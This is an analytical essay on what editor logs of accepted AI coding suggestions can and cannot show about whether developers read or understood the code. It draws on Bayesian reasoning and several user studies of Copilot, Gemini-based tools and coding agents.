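If a developer already knows what to write and accepts a suggestion because it matches, then the developer has checked the code and the tool has saved some typing. Programmers do work this way some of the time. Mozannar and colleagues cite research by Barke and colleagues, who call it "acceleration mode", in which the programmer knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. In "exploration mode", the programmer is unsure what to write and looks to the suggestions for ideas. It is hard to confirm from the log that a developer already knew what to write, because the log doesn't record what the developer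 had in mind before the suggestion appeared.

The argument for rubber-stamping starts from reading time:

1. Developers have to read code to notice a fault in it.
2. Reading takes a minimum amount of time.
3. The developer accepted the suggestion in less than that time.

A developer who already knows what the line should be can check a suggestion much faster than one who doesn't. Fast acceptance therefore suggests that nobody examined the code only if this possibility has been ruled out. Acceptance time also excludes any checking done after the developer pressed Tab.

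Deferred checking is a third explanation, because a developer who accepts a line after 0.8 seconds may still study it afterwards.

A developer who accepts a suggestion 0.8 seconds after it appears may have recognised the line, may be about to read it, or may never read it. The log can show the same "shown" and "accepted" times in all three cases.

Acceptance rates are similarly hard to interpret in research on trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) doesn't use the acceptance rate to measure trust, because acceptance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) adds that even if acceptance did measure trust, it wouldn't show whether the trust was appropriate. A developer who rightly trusts a tool to write routine code and one who wrongly trusts it to write encryption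 code may accept suggestions equally fast.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change the odds between two explanations:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation under explanation A ÷ chance under explanation B)

Suppose developers who recognise a one-line suggestion accept it within a second 80% of the time. Suppose also that developers who accept without reading accept it that quickly 70% of the time, and take longer otherwise because they are looking elsewhere. If an analyst considers the two explanations equally likely before seeing a fast acceptance, seeing one raises the probability that the developer recognised the suggestion from 50% to 53%, because the odds go from 1 to 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14.

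An analyst who was 80% sure that the developer wasn't reading the suggestion would still be 78% sure after seeing the log entry. Two managers with opposite opinions of a developer can therefore see the same entry and both reasonably keep their opinions.

Collecting more entries doesn't solve the problem. If each fast acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.14, ten of them would raise the probability of recognition from 50% to 79%. But if the true chance of a fast acceptance were 70% when the developer recognizes the code and 80% when they don't read it, the same ten would lower that probability to 21%. An analyst would need very accurate estimates of both chances just to know whether fast acceptances raise or lower the probability of recognition. The calculation also treats the ten acceptances as independent, although they might all be lines of one function, accepted in the same frame of mind.

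### Facts that would separate the explanations

Some other facts would change the odds much more. In this hypothetical table, all three explanations start equally likely. Each cell gives the chance of the observation under that explanation, followed by the explanation's updated probability.

| Observation | Recognition | Deferred checking | No reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one familiar line within a second | 0.80 → 36% | 0.75 → 33% | 0.70 → 31% |
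| Accepts 20 lines that use an unfamiliar library within a second | 0.05 → 4% | 0.60 → 44% | 0.70 → 52% |
| Edits or tests the code within two minutes | 0.30 → 23% | 0.80 → 62% | 0.20 → 15% |
| Accepts a planted error and leaves it in place for ten minutes | 0.05 → 5% | 0.05 → 5% | 0.90 → 90% |

The length and novelty of a suggestion limit how quickly a developer could recognise the code. Someone who accepts 20 unfamiliar lines in a second almost certainly hasn't read them yet, though they may do so afterwards. An analyst could estimate novelty by checking whether the project already contains similar code or uses the same library.

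Familiarity with the code is harder to measure, and a developer's seniority may be a poor substitute. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed another 14 at work. It found that developers' understanding of code depended on whether they had written it themselves or it followed their team's shared conventions, not on their seniority. A record of who wrote the rest of the file may therefore be a better measure of familiarity than a job title.

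If a programmer edits a suggestion after accepting it, that is evidence that they put off checking it. In the 21-programmer study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants were about three times as likely to edit an accepted suggestion if they had deferred checking it than if they had checked it first. If the two behaviors were equally common, an edit would raise the probability that the programmer had deferred checking from 50% to 75%, while no edit would lower it only to 36%.

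Running the code also suggests that the developer is checking it, but developers can run code and still miss a fault. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) describes a small experiment in which three participants failed to notice that their program did not put tied results in alphabetical order. One of them had not run the code at all, but the other two apparently had, so a missing test run would have been a warning sign in only one of the three cases.

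Planting errors in suggestions is the most informative test, because developers who recognise the code should respond differently from those who don't read it. A programmer who expects `count++` will usually refuse `count--`. Checking the file again some minutes later gives developers who accept first and review afterwards time to fix the line. This test is easier to run in a classroom than at a company, which would have to remove every planted error before it reached customers and whose developers might resent being tested.

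### The Clover experiment

The Clover study by Hutchison and colleagues used planted errors of this kind. Its 55 students were taking the second introductory programming course at Temple University in Philadelphia. They received extra credit for taking part, whatever their results. Their instructor normally prohibited generative AI but made an exception so they could gain experience with it.

After a 15-minute warm-up, students worked on the "rainfall problem", a common exercise in research on programming education. Google's Gemini 3 generated the suggestions, and 26 tests checked the finished program.

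The average student saw about 73 suggestions, accepted 18, pressed Tab on another 18 but then changed or deleted them, and ignored 36. The researchers calculated each student's averages for the session and compared them using rank correlations.

| Measure | Correlation with share of checks failed | Correlation with tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted with Tab | 0.73 | −0.10 |
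| Average dwell time | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Share of checks failed | – | −0.17 |

Students with longer dwell times tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and, with 55 students, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data are consistent with a correlation anywhere from about −0.49 to 0.01.

Dwell time may also add no information beyond the Tab rate. Students with higher Tab rates had shorter dwell times (a correlation of −0.47), so the two measures partly overlap. Adjusting for the Tab rate changes the correlation between dwell time and failed checks from −0.26 to about +0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a group this size.

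None of these correlations measures fast acceptance itself, because average dwell time includes every suggestion, and students ignored half of them. A more direct test would check whether students who responded quickly to the planted lines were more likely to accept them, which session averages can't show.

### What passing a check shows

A student who never looks at the suggestions will pass every attention check, because Clover counts a planted line as rejected if the student types something else, runs the program or clicks elsewhere.

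These three hypothetical students show the problem.

| Student | Ordinary suggestions accepted | Planted lines accepted | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts often without reading | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Reads and refuses bad lines | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| Ignores most suggestions | 10% | 10% | 90% |

The student who reads suggestions and the one who ignores most of them pass equally often. The gap between the two acceptance rates measures attention better, since it is 50 percentage points for the student who reads and zero for the other two. Differences in how often students ignored suggestions could also explain part of the 0.73 correlation, because students who accept few suggestions pass most checks whether or not they read them.

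A student who fails a check wasn't necessarily inattentive either. Clover records a pass if a student presses Tab on `count--` and corrects it immediately, but a failure if the student corrects it two minutes later. Hutchison and colleagues call the planted lines "inconsistent" rather than "incorrect" because later changes could still make them work.

Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted suggestions quickly and then ran the code to check its logic. Students with shorter dwell times ran their code more often (a correlation of −0.47). Those who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks, but they also tended to pass more tests, though that correlation was only 0.26.

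The test results are too crude to show much about the quality of students' work. Twenty-two of the 55 students passed all 26 tests, and the average student passed 10.4. Those 22 students account for the entire average (22 × 26 ÷ 55 = 10.4), so the other 33 must have passed almost none. Some of their programs did not compile, so a nearly finished program with one misplaced bracket could score the same as an empty file.

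The paper's account of dwell time is also inconsistent. Its results give a correlation of −0.17 between dwell time and tests passed, so students who looked longer tended to do slightly worse, but its discussion links longer dwell times to slightly better performance. The correlation is too small to give either claim much support.

### From students to professionals

The study compares students with one another, so it doesn't show that any one student paid less attention when accepting more suggestions. Weaker students may have accepted more because they had fewer ideas of their own, and missed more planted lines because they knew less Java. In that case, telling them to press Tab less often might not help them notice faults.

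The pattern could be weaker or reversed among professionals. Hutchison and colleagues note that experienced programmers may recognise and reject a bad suggestion at a glance, so a short dwell time can be a sign of skill. Professionals may also have to maintain the code they accept, whereas the students had little to lose. But experience doesn't guarantee attention. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved a dangerous command.

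### Similar logs, different understanding

Measuring understanding requires asking people about the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%.

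The differences within the AI group are more relevant to interpreting logs. Four participants asked the assistant for code, pasted it in and did little else. They averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had the assistant write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. A log of accepted code would look almost the same for both groups, because the second group asked its questions after accepting the code.

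Groups of four and two are far too small for reliable averages, and people who ask questions may learn more whether or not they use AI. Still, the example shows that people can accept a complete solution and understand it well. To distinguish the two groups, an analyst would need the chat messages participants sent after accepting the code.

Nine participants pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it. Retyping took longer but made no notable difference to quiz scores. But in the Clover study, students who typed out more suggestions tended to fail fewer attention checks. Retyping may make people look at each character in a line of code without helping them understand what the line does.

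Shen and Tamkin also found that participants who spent more time actively coding got lower quiz scores, both with and without AI. They attribute this to experience, since more experienced programmers needed less time and already knew more. This partly supports interpreting fast acceptance as efficient work, because it shows that speed can come from competence.

Time spent looking at AI output can be just as misleading. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application, first without Copilot and then with it. They passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it, but their scores on questions about the code did not improve (52% without Copilot and 48% with it).

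Qiao and colleagues then split the students by how well they understood the code after using Copilot.

| Behaviour while using Copilot | Eight higher scorers | Seven lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of session spent viewing Copilot's output | 8.2% | 24.0% |
| Share of session spent writing code | 20.6% | 10.7% |
| Times they went from writing code to viewing code | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The students who understood least spent about three times as much of the session looking at Copilot's suggestions and answers. Judged by viewing time, they would seem the most engaged. But they may have needed longer because they found the code hard to follow, or read the answers without connecting them to the rest of the program.

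Going back to look at code after writing it was a better sign of understanding. The researchers counted how often students did this by watching recordings, but an editor could log some instances, such as when a developer scrolls back to an accepted function. The study can't show that looking back causes understanding, because students who were already better programmers may do it more.

### How people accept an agent's edits

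Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, without being able to see all of their own code, the students answered questions about which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular part changed.

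The agent users built more accurate websites but understood them much less. The researchers also compared agent users by how they handled the agent's edits. The background score comes from a quiz students took before starting.

| How users handled the agent's edits | Users | Comprehension score | Background score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
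| Rejected the edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Clicked "Accept All" | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Some people used more than one method, so the rows overlap. Every method except rejecting or changing the edits would give an acceptance rate of 100%, but average comprehension differed by 16 percentage points between automatic and file-by-file acceptance. Logs that record how users accepted edits are therefore more informative than a count of acceptances.

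Much of the 16-point difference may reflect prior knowledge, because people who accepted each file separately also scored 11 points higher on the background quiz. The groups had only six and seven people, so the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Even the people who accepted each file separately scored below the average for chatbot users.

People who rejected or changed suggested edits understood the code no better than those who clicked "Accept All". Changing a suggestion shows that someone looked at part of the code, but these results give no reason to think that people who make more changes understand the whole program better.

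### What surviving code shows about understanding

Persistence and survival can be tested like fast acceptance, by asking how likely the observation is under each explanation. Suppose that after a month, 70% of the functions developers understand are unchanged, compared with 75% of those they don't understand. Finding a function unchanged would then lower the odds that its developer understood it by only about 7% (0.70 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.93).

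Code that nobody understands can persist because it works and needs no changes, or because developers are afraid to change it. Suppose an AI-written function converts dates between time zones, and its output is an hour off for one new customer. A developer who doesn't understand the function might leave it alone and add a line elsewhere that subtracts an hour for that customer. The function would look stable in the version history because people were avoiding it.

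Developers may rewrite a suggestion the same day they accept it because they understand it. Someone might accept a 30-line function, see that a standard library does the same job, and replace it with a single call. A persistence measure would count that as a failure, even though replacing the function takes more understanding than keeping it.

A large gap between acceptance and persistence is equally hard to interpret. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) lists a study in which developers accepted 82% of suggestions, but retention in the final codebase was only 52%. The developers may have accepted suggestions carelessly and had to clean up afterward, or they may have used them as rough drafts and rewritten them with care.

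Developers who keep more code may understand less of it. Among the agent users in the study by Balepur and colleagues, those whose final JavaScript file had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments tended to understand their code better. Longer files would usually have more accepted and retained characters. The finding is only a correlation, and the longer programs may have been harder to understand for other reasons.

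Asking people to change surviving code is a better test of whether they understand it. Balepur and colleagues gave students 20 minutes, without the agent, to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to the websites they had just built. Students who had used the agent to build their websites started with better ones but did not do much better at extending them. Across both groups, students did better if their original website worked well and also if they had scored well on the comprehension questions.

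Version history provides weaker evidence of the same kind. If the developer who accepted a function later changes it correctly, they probably understood at least the part they changed. This evidence is becoming less useful as agents do more of the maintenance, because an agent may have made the later change too.

### When reading every line is unnecessary

Developers could object that they don't need to read every line an assistant writes. They rarely inspect the machine code a compiler produces or the source code of every library they use, and much of the assistant's code is routine. If tests would catch a mistake, also reading the code may be a waste of time.

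This is often right. The time worth spending on reading a line depends roughly on four things:

value of reading = chance of a fault × chance the tests miss it × chance reading catches it × cost of the fault

Suppose a line has a 1% chance of being wrong, the tests miss 10% of faults, reading the line would catch half of the faults the tests miss, and a fault that nobody catches would take two hours to fix. Reading the line then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 7,200 seconds, or 3.6 seconds, of repair time. A developer who needs five seconds to read the line would save time on average by skipping it.

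Now suppose the line controls who can see medical records, no test covers it, and a fault would create 100 hours of work. If the other figures stay the same, it is worth spending up to 30 minutes reading the line.

Efficient work and rubber-stamping can therefore be the same act. The developer who accepts the low-risk line without examining it is also using time sensibly. The objection defends this decision, but a fast acceptance still isn't evidence that anyone read the code. The log also doesn't show whether skipping the line was sensible, because it doesn't record how good the tests are or how serious a mistake would be.

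Tests are also a poor substitute for understanding the code. One student in the study by Qiao and colleagues passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on the comprehension questions. The student reported copying and pasting Copilot's first solution, which was correct. That was enough to finish the exercise, but it might not be enough if the code later failed in a way the tests did not cover. If the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may also contain the same misunderstanding.

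Developers commonly miss faults in the code they accept. In a survey by Latif and colleagues, 99.1% of developers said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. These are self-reports, and a developer who has accepted thousands of suggestions needs only one such case to answer yes. Developers who said they read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, which suggests that reading catches some faults that other checks miss.

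A reasonable standard is that developers should take more care where mistakes are more likely or would do more harm. Suppose one developer accepts everything within a second, while another accepts closing brackets within a second but spends 40 seconds on code that controls access to customer data. If most of their suggestions are trivial, their median times to accept will be almost the same. Comparing each developer's times on routine and risky code would reveal the difference, if the analyst adjusted for the length of the suggestions and counted the time each developer spent on the code after accepting it.
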